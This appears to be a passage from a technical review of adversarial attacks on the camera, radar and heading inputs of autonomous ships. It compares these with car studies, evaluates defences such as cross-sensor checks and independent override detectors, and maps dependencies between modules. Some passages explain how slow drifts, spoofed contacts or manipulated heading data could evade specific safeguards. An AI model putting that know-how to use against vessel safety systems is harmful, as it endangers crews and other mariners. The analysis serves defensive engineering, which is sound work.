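These results may not apply to ships, mainly because encounters at sea last much longer. A car at 30 mph takes about 2.2 seconds to cover the 30 m between the start of the stop-sign test and the point where it has to brake. In the example encounter, own ship has 400 seconds before the collision. In that time, its camera takes 4,000 images at ten frames a second, and a radar with a 2.5-second cycle completes 160 scans. An attacker with a printed pattern would have to fool the detector for minutes, through waves, changing light and a steady increase in the target's apparent size. A few seconds of clear detections could be enough to start a track.

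A ship's slow response also protects it from brief false targets. Suppose a ship can turn at 0.2° per second and recalculates its route every 30 seconds, as in the Genoa simulation. A false target that affects only one calculation can turn it by at most 6°. If the ship is moving at 6 m/s and then turns straight back, it ends up less than 20 m to the side of its original path. A car can make a dangerous swerve or an emergency stop in far less time.

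Some of the car attacks would lose most of their effect at sea. At 6 m/s, a vessel travels only 15 m during a 2.5-second delay, which matters in a tight harbour but hardly at all in open water. The attack that depends on a changing view uses a bias that varies with the viewing angle. This bias would change very little on a steady collision course, because the bearing stays constant and the camera view stays on the same side of the other ship. The attack could still make a ship that was going to pass safely appear to turn towards own ship, because the viewing angle changes during a safe pass.

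Slow turning, however, makes missed targets more dangerous. The earlier calculations assumed that own ship could turn 45° instantly. If it turns at 0.2° per second, the clearance is much smaller.

| Turn to starboard begins | Clearance with an instant 45° turn | Clearance at 0.2° per second |
|---|---|---|
| 400 s before the collision | 1,300 m | 885 m |
| 200 s before | 650 m | 265 m |
| 100 s before | 325 m | 70 m |

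These distances are measured between the ships' centres, so 70 m could mean contact for large ships. A turn that begins 100 seconds before the collision point is almost useless, even though the ships are still about 850 m apart. As with the car with gentle brakes, the decision has to come early, when the target is small in the image and the detector is least reliable.

Slowing down is less useful for ships than for cars. When a car's detector is uncertain about an object, the car can often stop within a few tens of metres. A large ship takes far longer to slow down, and the Genoa planner does not reduce speed at all.

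How long an attack can last also depends on the attacker's access. *A Taxonomy of System-Level Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Autonomous Vehicles* (Jamshidiyan Tehrani, Kim and colleagues, 2025) lists a 95% crash rate for *SlowTrack*, one of the earlier delay attacks, when the attacker could alter the images directly. Ma and colleagues found that *SlowTrack* caused far too little delay when delivered through a projector. An attacker who can alter a ship's image stream could keep up the same error for minutes.

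The car results therefore transfer best to two situations at sea. The first is a harbour, where encounters are short and begin at close range. The second is an attack by someone who controls the image stream. A long encounter helps this attacker because even a slow drift has time to become a large error in the predicted closest approach. The car results probably overstate the danger from a printed pattern in open water. These conclusions rest on reasoning about how the attacks work, and a different detector or tracker could change them.

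### The missing experiment at sea

Nobody appears to have published an experiment that traces the effects of an attack on a vessel's images through detection, tracking and collision avoidance to the course the vessel takes. Such an experiment would settle whether these attacks can change what a vessel does.

The best evidence that experiments of this kind are lacking for vessels is the taxonomy by Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues. They looked for studies in which an attack on a vehicle's neural networks changed the vehicle's behaviour. Of the 9,748 papers they started with, dated January 2017 to January 2024, 21 met their criteria, and none of those concerned a vessel. They excluded two studies of attacks on autonomous ships because neither ran the ship's system. A much narrower search of more recent preprints also found no such experiment on a vessel, but it could easily have missed one.

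Each of the published ship studies covers part of the chain from an attack on perception to a change in what the ship does. *Vulnerability of Clean-Label Poisoning Attack for Object Detection* proposes a scenario in which a poisoned detector classifies an approaching boat as a ferry, the collision-avoidance system fails to detect the boat, and pirates can reach the ship. The last steps are less certain than the scenario suggests, because basic trackers and many planners ignore class labels.

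*A deep reinforcement learning framework for robust maritime collision avoidance* tests a learned collision-avoidance policy in encounters with other ships while an attacker falsifies own ship's GPS position. The attack involves no images. Like the attacks in the Genoa studies, it alters the planner's input directly. Together with the detector tests from earlier sections, these studies make it plausible that an image attack could change a ship's course, but they cannot show how often it would.

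Multiplying results from separate studies does not give a valid estimate of the collision rate. If a detector misses a ship in 70% of images, and a vessel collides in half of the runs in which its planner is missing a track, the collision rate is not necessarily 35%. As the stop-sign experiments showed, a 70% miss rate can lead to failure every time or never, depending on which images the detector misses.

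### Collisions of uncrewed vessels

Real accidents could in principle provide evidence where experiments do not. In 2026, the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) completed an investigation of a collision on Lake Erie on 10 August 2024, which The Maritime Executive's *NTSB Calls for Better Regulation of USV Navigational Safety* describes. A 45-foot motorboat travelling at about 20 knots hit a 16-foot uncrewed research boat belonging to the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA). The motorboat's operator had minor injuries, and the research boat was a total loss.

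The fault was in perception, although no object detector made an error. The research boat's navigation cameras were off while it held its position automatically and a pilot monitored it from home. The NTSB concluded that the boat had no proper lookout. Boating Industry's *NTSB Calls for Stronger Safety Standards for Uncrewed Surface Vessels* (2026) adds that the pilot was watching only passively, which the NTSB considered insufficient in an area with so many recreational boats.

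The motorboat's operator could not easily see the research boat either. Only about a foot of its hull was above the water, in waves of about three feet, and because it was made of fibreglass, it probably gave a weak radar echo. According to The Maritime Executive, AIS would have revealed the research boat's position, but the motorboat had its AIS and radar switched off, as the regulations allow for a boat of that size.

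Two days after the accident, the Coast Guard was asking for details of the research boat's collision-avoidance system, according to NOAA's incident record (2024). The published accounts of the NTSB's findings do not describe that system or suggest that anyone attacked it. The case is a warning about relying on a remote operator as the last safeguard, because the person assigned to monitor the boat from shore could not see the motorboat approaching with the cameras off.

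A second collision happened during a US Navy test off California. One autonomous boat stalled, and while officials were trying to fix a software fault, another boat struck its starboard side, went over its deck and landed back in the water. TRT World's *US Navy's drone fleet project, aimed to counter China* carries reporting on the collision by Reuters, which obtained videos of it.

The only explanation in TRT World comes from an unnamed person with direct knowledge of the matter, who blamed a combination of software failures and human error, including breakdowns in communication between the boats' onboard systems and autonomy software from another supplier. If that account is right, the problem was at an interface between modules, and the boats' sensors may have been working normally, even though failing to avoid a stationary boat in clear view would naturally suggest a failure of object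 detection. The Navy and both boatbuilders declined to comment.

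## Safeguards that stop a perception error from spreading

Later modules can still catch an object detector's error. The software can compare each detection with other sensors, steer further away from a target whose track is uncertain, or hand control to a simpler backup system or a remote operator. A false target that only the camera reports is fairly easy to catch, but a missed target or a slow drift can get past several safeguards.

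### Checking the sensors against each other

*Preventing Adversarial AI Attacks Against Autonomous Situational Awareness* (Walter, Barrett and Tam, 2025) proposes Data Fusion Cyber Resilience (DFCR), a defence developed at the University of Plymouth. DFCR runs separate YOLOv8 detectors on the camera image, the radar display and a display of AIS reports. Each detector gives every object it reports, called a contact, a confidence score from 0 to 1. Three checks then raise or lower each score.

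The agreement check tests whether the other sensors detect the same object. For example, if a ship broadcasts its position on AIS and is within radar range, the radar should also show an echo.

The position check compares where each sensor places the object. A 3 × 3 matrix converts a point on the radar display into a point in the camera image. The conversion is imprecise, so the software treats each position as a probability distribution.

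The size check compares the length and width in a ship's AIS message with the size of its radar echo. Suppose an attacker sends false AIS data that place an oil tanker at the position of a buoy. The buoy's echo matches the AIS position but is much too small for a tanker.

After each check, the software updates the score:

Cₖ = min(max(Cₖ₋₁ + δₖsₖ, 0), 1)

C₀ is the detector's original score, and Cₖ is the score after check k. The value of sₖ is +1 if the contact passes the check and −1 if it fails. The developer chooses the adjustment δₖ, and Walter and colleagues give 0.3 as an example. If δₖ is 0.3 for all three checks, a score of 0.6 rises to 1 if the contact passes them all and falls to 0 if it fails them all.

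The order of the checks can matter because the formula limits the score to between 0 and 1 after each one. A contact at 0.8 that passes two checks and then fails one ends at 0.7. If it fails first and then passes two, it ends at 1. Walter and colleagues also give a version that adds up all three adjustments before limiting the score, and it produces 1 in both cases.

DFCR keeps all contacts and shows the adjusted score to a remote operator, who can investigate anything unusual. Walter and colleagues suggest that another algorithm could also use the score.

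### How much DFCR improved the confidence scores

Walter and colleagues tested DFCR on recordings that the uncrewed boat Bauza made near Plymouth between 2022 and 2024. They measured the mean squared error of the confidence scores. A real contact should score 1 and a false one 0, so a false contact with a confidence of 0.7 has a squared error of 0.49.

| Test | Detectors alone | With DFCR | Alternative defence |
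|---|---|---|---|
| Clean data | 0.17 | 0.12 | – |
| Altered images | 0.50 | 0.32 | 0.20 (JPEG compression) |
| Patches in the camera image | 0.25 | 0.00 | 0.20 (training on attacked images) |
| One spoofed AIS or radar contact | 0.51 | 0.00 | – |
| Three spoofed contacts | 0.64 | 0.51 | – |
| Five spoofed contacts | 0.62 | 0.44 | – |

In 300 scenes without an attack, DFCR raised the average confidence in real contacts from 0.62 to 0.75, but the scores also became more spread out. The reported range means that DFCR lowered at least one real contact's score to 0.23 or less, below the detectors' initial threshold of 0.3.

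The attacker altered images to make the detectors report AIS and radar contacts that did not exist. The DFCR defence reduced the error by 35%, but JPEG compression alone reduced it by 61%. Average confidence in the false contacts was 0.69 without a defence, 0.54 with DFCR and 0.33 with compression. A likely reason for DFCR's modest result is that the attack targeted two sensors at once, so the false contacts could confirm each other.

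JPEG compression discards fine detail, including some of the attacker's changes. Walter and colleagues object that it could also erase small, distant vessels, that its results varied more, and that other researchers have produced attacks that survive it. The first objection matters at sea, where distant vessels already take up little of the image. However, Walter and colleagues did not measure how many real contacts the detector would have missed because of compression, so their results do not establish that DFCR is the better choice against this attack.

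The patch patterns created false contacts only in the camera image. DFCR reduced the confidence in each false contact to zero because no radar echo or AIS report matched it. Adding 197 attacked images to the detector's training data helped much less. This is a strong result for DFCR, but attacks on a single sensor are the easiest kind for it to catch.

DFCR worked best against a single spoofed contact. It eliminated the error with one false contact, but reduced it by only 20% with three and 29% with five. The average confidence in the false contacts was 0 with one, 0.69 with three and 0.64 with five. These results contradict Walter and colleagues' argument that DFCR works better as the number of spoofed contacts rises because the checks have more information to compare.

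The results improved slightly between three and five contacts, but about a third of that improvement also appeared without DFCR. A more likely explanation for the overall pattern is that some false AIS contacts matched false radar contacts and passed the checks. An attacker who can inject one false AIS message can probably inject several, so the results for three and five contacts are a better guide to a determined attack.

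### Missed ships and real kayaks

Every attack in these tests created false targets, and none hid a real one. DFCR can only adjust the scores of contacts that a detector has reported, so if an attack hides a ship from the camera, there is no camera contact to adjust. The ship's radar contact may also receive a lower confidence score because the camera does not confirm it. The risk is greatest for a boat without AIS. Walter and colleagues suggest that DFCR could help detect patches that conceal an object, but they did not test this.

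Walter and colleagues also measured confidence scores, not the vessel's course. No planner used the scores, so it is unknown how many wrong manoeuvres DFCR would prevent or cause. DFCR also increased the average processing time from 0.10 to 0.28 seconds per image. A vessel moving at 6 m/s travels about 1 m in the extra time, but a computer that needs 0.28 seconds per image can process fewer than four images a second. Walter and colleagues had not yet optimised the code, and they note that an attacker might overload the system by adding many contacts.

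The DFCR checks that catch a false boat can also reject a real one. Suppose the camera detector reports a kayak with a confidence of 0.6, and each check adds 0.3 if the kayak passes and subtracts 0.3 if it fails. The kayak has no AIS and its radar echo is too weak to detect, so it fails the agreement and size checks. It passes the position check because it is in a plausible place. Its confidence becomes 0.6 − 0.3 − 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.3. Software with a threshold of 0.5 would then drop the kayak, which it would have kept without DFCR.

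Part of the problem is that the formula has no value for "cannot tell". If a check left the score unchanged when a sensor had no realistic chance of detecting the object, the kayak would end at 0.9. Larsen and Mathiassen's tracker improved for a similar reason when it stopped treating missing lidar detections of distant ships as evidence. Under that rule, however, a false kayak in the camera image would also end at 0.9, so adjusting the scores does not remove the trade-off for craft that only the camera detects.

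The precaution in Rule 7 of the COLREGs is a reason to keep a low-scoring contact, such as a kayak, rather than remove it. A low score is better used to alert an operator or increase caution, which requires a planner that can respond to uncertainty.

### Planning with more room

One safeguard is to keep further away from a target whose track is uncertain. *COLREGs Compliant Collision Avoidance and Grounding Prevention for Autonomous Marine Navigation* (Patil, Sudharsan et al., 2026) builds this into a velocity-obstacle planner, which avoids the cone of own-ship velocities that would lead to a collision.

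The planner starts with limits on the errors in the target's estimated position and velocity. It enlarges the target by the possible position error, which widens the cone. It then extends the cone in every direction by the possible velocity error. Any velocity still outside the cone should be safe for every error within the limits, as long as the target keeps its course and speed.

In the example encounter, an error of 1 m/s in the target's apparent speed was just enough to defeat a planner with a 300 m margin. If that planner allowed for a velocity error of 1 m/s, an attacker would need an error of about 2.3 m/s, making the target appear to move west at about 3.7 m/s instead of its true 6 m/s.

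This protection depends on realistic limits. If the planner takes those limits from the tracker's uncertainty estimate, a slow drift can defeat the protection, because the estimate stays small while the true error grows.

Allowing for position error makes false targets more disruptive. In the earlier example, a false stationary ship 2,000 m to the east ruled out courses from about 22° to 158° for a planner that keeps 1 nautical mile away. A 100 m allowance widens that range to about 13° to 167°.

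Patil and colleagues tested the planner in two simulated encounters near shallow water, with all ships moving at 10 m/s. Own ship came no closer than 552 m to a single head-on ship, and no closer than 597 m when a second ship was also crossing. Each calculation took less than 6 milliseconds. These results show that the planner can keep a safe distance and is fast enough to use. Patil and colleagues do not report how large the track errors were or how the planner would have done without the enlarged cones, so the tests do not show how much the allowance for uncertainty helps.

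### Checking whether the tracker is overconfident

A tracker can underestimate its errors. In their May 2026 study of simulated 2 m boats, Zhang and colleagues address this by comparing the uncertainty that the Kalman filter reports with an estimate of its actual error, calculated from the differences between the filter's predictions and the measurements that follow. If the measurements are consistently further from the predictions than the reported uncertainty implies, the filter is underestimating its error.

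They express the result as a trust factor:

t = 1/(‖P − P̂‖ + 1)

P is the covariance matrix that the filter reports, P̂ is the matrix estimated from the differences, and ‖P − P̂‖ is the size of the gap between them after scaling. The trust factor t is 1 when there is no gap, 0.5 when the gap is 1, and 0.2 when the gap is 4. If several ships pose a risk, the method uses the lowest of their trust factors.

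The trust factor affects how the collision-avoidance policy learns. During training, experiences based on unreliable tracks count for less, so the policy is less likely to learn bad habits from them. When the boat is under way, a separate safety layer checks the policy's commands and corrects them if necessary. It uses a covariance at least as large as both P and P̂ and widens the avoided cone accordingly. The angle from the centre of the cone to its edge is:

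α = arctan(e⊥/(d − e∥)) + arcsin(R/(d − e∥))

Here, d is the estimated distance to the target, R is the safety radius, and e∥ and e⊥ are the largest expected position errors along and across the line to the target. At the start of the example encounter, with a safety radius of 300 m, an error of 60 m in both directions gives an angle of 6.2°. If the measurements suggest an error of 600 m instead, the angle grows to 18.3°.

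In heavy traffic, wide cones can leave a boat with no permitted velocity. The safety layer therefore permits a velocity inside the cone if the boat has enough room to brake or turn away.

Zhang and colleagues compared three versions of the system in 200 scenarios for each number of target ships from three to ten. A run succeeded if the boat reached its goal without a collision or timeout.

| Version | Success with 3 to 10 ships | Success with 10 ships |
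|---|---|---|
| Existing safety layer (CBF-VO) | 88.0% | 68.5% |
| New safety layer | 93.6% | 82.0% |

The learned policy without any safety layer succeeded in 83.6% of runs overall. The new layer took an average of 3.4 milliseconds per step, well within the 100 available. These are useful gains, but the boat still failed in almost one in five runs with ten ships.

It also complied with the COLREGs in only 52.3% of head-on and give-way crossing encounters, up from 49.0%. Zhang and colleagues used a demanding test, which required the vessel to manoeuvre early and substantially, keep a safe distance and pass on a valid side. Even so, a vessel that complies about half the time is hard for human crews to predict.

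The comparison does not show how much of the improvement comes from judging credibility, because the new safety layer also includes the allowance for braking and turning. Zhang and colleagues also do not clearly state whether these runs included the late, noisy measurements they used to test the policies.

The method is better suited to faults than to a careful attack. Sudden noise or a delay produces large differences between predictions and measurements, which lower the trust factor and widen the cone. A slow drift keeps these differences small, so the trust factor can stay close to 1 while the track moves away from the real ship. Zhang and colleagues did not test such a drift.

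### A separate obstacle detector that can brake

A planner cannot leave more room around a ship that is missing from its list of tracked objects. A second detector can help if it uses a different method to find obstacles and can act independently of the main system. In *Perception Simplex*, Bansal, Kim and colleagues (2022) added such a detector to a simulated self-driving car.

The main system handles normal driving and uses neural networks to detect objects. The second detector uses a geometric rule. It follows lidar points outwards along the ground and reports an obstacle where the slope rises sharply. It does not classify the obstacle, because a car has to avoid any solid object in its path.

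For each obstacle the lidar detector finds, the safety software checks whether the main system has found it too. If not, the software checks whether the car and the obstacle could collide within the time the car needs to stop. If they could, the software overrides the main system and brakes. The override can therefore respond to a missed obstacle without determining why the neural network missed it.

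This simple rule has an advantage that neural networks lack. Bansal and colleagues could calculate how tall an obstacle must be for the lidar detector to find it at a given distance. From that distance, they derived a maximum safe speed:

v = √((aL)² + 2aD) − aL

The car's braking deceleration is a, the longest computing delay is L, and the distance available for stopping is D. With a = 7.5 m/s² and L = 0.01 seconds, the speed limit in the test was 17.71 m/s, which corresponds to a stopping distance of about 21 m.

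Bansal and colleagues also ran the lidar detector on 16 clear-weather scenes from Waymo's road recordings. It automatically matched 7,402 of the 7,565 obstacles that posed a risk of collision. The researchers inspected the remaining 163 by eye and attributed 153 to inaccurate labels and ten to a vehicle that the software had split into several boxes. They concluded that the detector had missed nothing, but that conclusion relies partly on their own judgement of those 163 cases.

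In the simulator, a vehicle ahead was removed from the main system's list of objects. When the car with the override started below the speed limit, its outcomes were identical to those of a car that braked from the first moment. Immediate braking is the right comparison because some runs started too close for any car to stop. Above the limit, the car with the override collided more often than the one that braked immediately.

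The guarantee applies only to stationary obstacles that are tall enough. It also assumes that nobody has attacked the lidar and that the weather has not reduced its range too far. Typical values that Bansal and colleagues cite imply that haze cuts the range to a tenth and dense fog to a hundredth.

A ship could use the same design, but probably not the same detector. The geometric rule needs a lidar return from the ground in front of the obstacle, and moving water provides one less reliably than a road does. The lidar's limited range is a bigger problem. If a ship decelerates at 0.05 m/s² (an illustrative value), its lidar is reliable up to 50 m, and the delay is one second, the formula gives a maximum safe speed of about 2.2 m/s, or just over 4 knots. At 6 m/s, the ship needs 360 m to stop.

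Radar has enough range for a simple rule to flag any strong echo that is missing from the main system's tracks. But this check would miss many of the small craft that only the camera can detect. It would also have to share as few inputs as possible with the main system, or one attack could defeat both.

### Slowing down, stopping and calling for help

Emergency braking suits a car with a stationary obstacle ahead, but the safest response for a ship is less obvious. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026), a study of remotely driven road vehicles, distinguishes a safe state from a minimal risk condition, the state that a vehicle's safety mechanism brings it to after a fault. A minimal risk condition can still be more dangerous than people would normally accept, as when a car stops in a motorway lane. A ship that stops in a shipping lane is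 in a similar position.

Christensen and colleagues explain that under the IMO's code for autonomous ships, each automated function has an operational design domain, the conditions in which it is meant to work. Outside those conditions, the function is in a degraded state. The ship as a whole has an operational envelope, and if it leaves that envelope, it should enter a fallback state that its designers defined in advance. These limits only help if the software detects that the ship has crossed them. Fog may be easy to recognise, but the software may miss an attack because the attacked detector can report an empty sea with high confidence.

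**Slowing down** can give the software or an operator more time. Rule 8 of the COLREGs requires vessels to reduce speed or stop if necessary to avoid a collision or gain time to assess the situation. Suppose an alert sounds 200 seconds before the collision in the example encounter, and the remote operator needs three minutes to take over. If own ship keeps its speed, the operator has 20 seconds left and the ships are about 170 m apart. If own ship immediately starts decelerating at 0.05 m/s², it stops about 840 m short of the crossing point, and the target passes ahead.

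The same response can be dangerous when own ship is the stand-on vessel. Suppose the target comes from port instead, and its crew turn 45° to starboard at the start of the encounter to pass behind own ship, which would leave about 1,300 m between them. If own ship begins to stop at that moment, the gap falls to about 255 m. If it could stop instantly, it would lie directly in the target's new path. The target's crew could turn again, but first they would have to notice that own ship was slowing down.

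Stopping also takes away much of a ship's ability to steer, because a rudder needs water flowing past it. A current of 0.5 m/s would carry a drifting ship 300 m in ten minutes, which may be harmless in open water but not near rocks. In fog, Rule 19 accounts for this by requiring a vessel that cannot avoid a close encounter ahead to slow to the minimum speed at which it can keep its course, and to stop if necessary.

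Attackers could also exploit an automatic stop. Patil and colleagues' planner stops the ship if it cannot find a safe velocity, so an attacker who adds enough false targets could stop the ship where pirates can board it. The Genoa planner gradually reduces its safety distance instead, which would keep the ship moving but might take it too close to a real vessel. Neither response is safe in every situation, so designers need different fallbacks for open water, traffic lanes and harbours, and for give-way and stand-on vessels.

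**A remote operator** can recognise situations that the software handles badly, but needs time to understand them. Christensen and colleagues propose a system for the period between the alert and the operator's decision. It uses a vision-language model, which interprets images and text, to suggest one cautious manoeuvre with a short explanation, or no manoeuvre if it finds none suitable. The operator can override it immediately. The system may help with unusual hazards that ordinary detectors do not recognise, but it also depends on trustworthy camera images.

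If the control centre displays only the combined tracks, a ship missing from the planner's list is also missing from the operator's screen. Sending the original camera and radar images with each alert would let the operator look for the ship. If the attacker has changed the camera images before they leave the vessel, the operator has to rely on radar, AIS or a separate camera, and needs to know which of them is still reliable.

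## Mapping the dependencies between modules

A safeguard can fail because it relies on the same data as the module it is supposed to check. A remote operator cannot correct a false track if the screen shows nothing else, and a radar cannot confirm a camera's contact if one faulty compass has shifted the bearings from both. Engineers can find such cases before the vessel sails by mapping which module supplies data to which, then tracing how each error would spread.

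### Listing the modules and drawing the graph

The method has six steps:

1. List every module. For each interface, record what data cross it, how often, and whether they carry a time and an uncertainty.
2. Draw an arrow from each module to every module that uses its output.
3. For each module, write down which output error results from each input error.
4. Start from a collision or a grounding and follow the arrows backwards to the sensors.
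5. Mark where a safeguard should break each path, and list the safeguard's own inputs.
6. List everything the modules share besides data, such as power.

The arrows form a directed graph. Sitorus and colleagues write the same information as an equation for co-simulation, in which separate simulators, one for each subsystem, exchange data at set times:

u = Ly

Here, y lists all the module outputs and u lists all the module inputs. The matrix L has a 1 where an output feeds an input and a 0 everywhere else. An analyst can fill in L without knowing how the modules work inside, which is useful because suppliers often keep their software secret.

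This example uses a small vessel with nine modules. The camera and radar modules include their own object detectors. The display shows a remote operator the tracks and any alarms, and the operator can send a new course to the autopilot. The table has a row for each module that receives data and a column for each module that supplies it.

| Receives | Camera | Radar | AIS | Position and heading | Tracker | Risk assessment | Planner | Operator display |
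|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tracker | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Risk assessment | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Planner | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Autopilot | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Operator display | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Strictly, L needs a separate row for every input, so the tracker would have four rows with a single 1 in each. The table merges them to save space. It still shows which modules feed which, but using it to calculate u would incorrectly add the camera's output to the radar's.

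Each row shows what a module depends on, and each column shows which modules its errors can reach directly. The camera feeds only the tracker, while position and heading feed four modules.

If the merged table has all nine modules as both rows and columns, it can also be used to count routes. Squaring it as a matrix gives the number of two-step routes between each pair of modules, cubing it gives the number of three-step routes, and so on. The camera has two three-step routes and two four-step routes to the autopilot, while position and heading have eight routes in total. Of the 20 routes from a sensor to the autopilot, 16 pass through the tracker and the other four all start at position and heading, so a check on the tracker's output covers most of the routes.

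### What the matrix leaves out

L records only data links, so it does not capture common-cause failures, in which two modules with no link between them fail together because they share something else.

| Shared item | Modules that may share it | Possible result |
|---|---|---|
| Power supply | Camera, radar, tracker | All three stop at once |
| Computer | Camera detector, radar detector, tracker | One overloaded program delays the others |
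| Clock | All sensors, tracker | Contacts appear in the wrong place when own ship turns |
| Map | Tracker, planner | The tracker confuses a boat with the quay, and the planner misjudges the safe water |
| Training data | Several cameras' detectors | Every camera misses the same kind of ship |

If the camera and radar detectors run on the same computer, an attack that floods the camera detector with false objects could delay the radar's detections, even though L has a 0 between the two. The Plymouth defence, DFCR, has a similar weakness in principle, because a flaw in YOLOv8 could affect all three of its detectors.

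L also leaves out the feedback from the rudder to the sensors, which passes through the ship's movement at sea rather than a cable. When the autopilot turns the ship, the view from its camera and radar changes. An early wrong turn can bring another ship that was hidden into clear view, or move a visible one out of it.

A 1 in the matrix also doesn't show how strong a link is, which takes tests to measure, or whether the link is working at the moment. When a motorboat hit a research boat on Lake Erie, the research boat's navigation cameras were off, though a design drawing would presumably have included them. Engineers therefore need a separate matrix for each mode of operation, including the fallback modes.

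### Recording how errors change

The arrows show where an error can spread, but the error usually changes form as it passes through the modules. For example, the tracker turns a drifting position into a false velocity. An error-transformation table records how each module changes an error and under what conditions the module stops it.

| Module | Error that enters | Error that leaves | When the module stops it |
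|---|---|---|---|
| Tracker | Missed target | Missing track | The gap is short, or another sensor detects the ship |
| Tracker | False target | False track | It appears too rarely for confirmation |
| Tracker | Slowly drifting position | False velocity | Rarely |
| Risk assessment | Missing track | No alarm | Never |
| Risk assessment | False velocity | Wrong DCPA and TCPA | Both stay on the correct side of their limits |
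| Planner | Dangerous ship rated as safe | Own ship holds its course | The planner also checks the track, and the track is right |
| Planner | False track | Unnecessary turn | The false ship is far enough away |
| Autopilot | Wrong course order | Wrong course, steered accurately | Never |
| Operator display | Missing track | Empty water on the screen | Another image on the screen shows the ship |

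The entries describe a typical design. A tracker that treats every camera miss as strong evidence against a track would need a different first row. Wrong labels and late output need their own rows. Engineers should test the claim in each row, especially those containing "never" or "rarely".

### Tracing the paths to an accident

Tracing works backwards from the accident. Suppose own ship collides with the target ship in the example encounter because it held its course. The autopilot held the course because the planner commanded it to. The planner detected no danger because the risk assessment calculated a DCPA of 307 m instead of zero. The track used in that calculation had a velocity error of 1 m/s because the camera's boxes had drifted and the tracker gave them too much weight. The data had the right format and a believable value at every interface, so a simple range check would have missed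 the error at each one.

A wrong satellite position can cause a grounding without any error in object detection. If own ship is in the middle of a north-south channel 200 m wide, but its satellite position is 150 m too far west, the planner steers east to return to the middle and takes the ship 50 m beyond the channel's edge. Every other vessel's track may still be correct relative to own ship, so a check that compares the camera with the radar would find nothing wrong.

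The next step is to choose a safeguard for each path and find out what it relies on.

| Path | Safeguard | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Camera → tracker → planner → autopilot | Alarm for a strong radar echo without a track | Radar data that do not come through the tracker |
| Camera → tracker → display → autopilot | Operator checks the original radar image | A new link from the radar to the display |
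| Heading → tracker → risk assessment → planner → autopilot | Comparison with a second compass | Separate power and a separate connection |
| Position → planner → autopilot | Depth alarm from an echo sounder | A depth limit that does not depend on the charted position |

Each safeguard then gets its own row and column in L. This often exposes a weak point. For instance, if the radar alarm can act only by messaging the planner, it cannot help when the planner has stopped working.

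### A heading error moves two sensors together

The camera and the radar measure directions relative to the bow. To place a contact on a map, the tracker adds own ship's heading. If the heading is wrong by 3°, the plotted contacts from both sensors shift by 3° in the same direction. At the start of the example encounter, when the target is 3,394 m away, this error moves its plotted position by about 178 m. The camera and radar still agree, so a check that compares them would raise the confidence in a false position.

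AIS can reveal the error because the target ship broadcasts its own position, which does not depend on own ship's compass. But if the software takes a majority vote, the two wrong sensors outvote the right one. The disagreement also looks ordinary, because uncertain timing in AIS positions can shift a target just as far.

A constant heading error rotates the whole picture around own ship, so the DCPA remains zero and the collision is still visible. But the error also changes the target's apparent course by about 3°, which could reverse the give-way duty in an encounter close to the boundary between crossing and overtaking.

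A growing heading error is more dangerous because it creates a false velocity. If the heading drifts by 1° a minute, a target 3,394 m away appears to move sideways at 0.99 m/s. In the example, with the drift in the direction that makes the target appear to fall behind, the DCPA becomes about 392 m, and a planner with a 300 m margin does nothing. (This assumes that the autopilot uses satellite positions to hold the true course. One that steered by the faulty compass would also turn the ship.)

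At this steady rate of drift, the effect fades as the ships approach, because the same angle covers less distance at shorter range. The DCPA falls below 300 m after about 50 seconds, so the planner still acts, but late. To keep the DCPA above the limit, the heading would have to drift faster and faster. A failing compass is unlikely to drift this way for long, but an attacker who controls the heading data could make the heading do so.

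### The operator's screen

iTrust (2023), a cybersecurity research centre at the Singapore University of Technology and Design, notes in its guidelines that autonomous ships combine data from various systems and send the result to remote operators for review. The nine-module vessel works this way. In L, the display's row has a 1 only under the tracker and the risk assessment, which itself relies on the tracker. Every camera error that gets through the tracker can therefore mislead the planner and the operator in the same way.

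A safety calculation that counts this operator as an independent check greatly underestimates the risk. If the tracker has no track for a ship in 1 of 100 encounters, and the operator overlooks 1 in 10 of the dangerous ships on the screen, multiplying the two rates implies that both fail in 1 of 1,000 encounters. But the operator cannot notice a ship that the screen does not show, so both actually fail in 1 of 100.

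A direct link from the radar to the display gives the operator a view that does not depend on the tracker. If the radar image has the ship's bow at the top rather than north, the view does not depend on the compass either, so it also helps when the compass heading is wrong.

The original camera image adds less protection because, as iTrust warns, attackers could replace the live feed with a recording. If they did so before the signal splits between the detector and the operator, both would receive the recording.

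### Five methods on the same graph

Engineers have several established methods for analysing hazards. Each starts from a different question, so each finds different problems on the nine-module vessel.

| Method | Starting question | Finds most easily | Tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) | How can this module fail, and what follows? | Serious single failures | Combinations of failures |
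| Fault tree | What must go wrong for this accident to happen? | Combinations, and single points of failure | Causes that nobody put in the tree |
| Systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA) | Which control actions would be unsafe? | Accidents in which every part works as designed | How likely each accident is |
| Bayesian network | How does one event change the probability of others? | Failures that tend to occur together | Anything without usable probabilities |
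| Attack graph | What can an attacker reach from here? | Routes through the ship's networks | Accidental faults, and often the effect on the course |

**FMEA** goes through the modules one by one. Sitorus and colleagues explain that a failure mode is the way a fault shows itself, and that its effects can range from minor to severe. One entry for the tracker would be "no track for a real ship", with the effect "own ship holds its course" and a note that the display gives no warning. With nine modules and the five types of error, the list has about 45 entries, which a small team can manage. The list would include a heading error, but the failed comparison between camera and radar would be easy to overlook because it involves three modules.

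**A fault tree** starts with the accident and works down through "and" and "or" conditions to its causes. Suppose a vessel has no track for a real ship only if the camera, the radar and AIS all miss it. If they miss it in 5%, 2% and 10% of encounters, independently, the tree gives 0.05 × 0.02 × 0.1, or 1 in 10,000. If all three signals also pass through a computer that silently stops updating in 1 of 1,000 encounters, the total rises to about 11 in 10,000. Almost all of that comes from the computer, so better sensors would hardly reduce it. These figures are invented, but the problem is common when a calculation multiplies the failure rates of parts that share a dependency.

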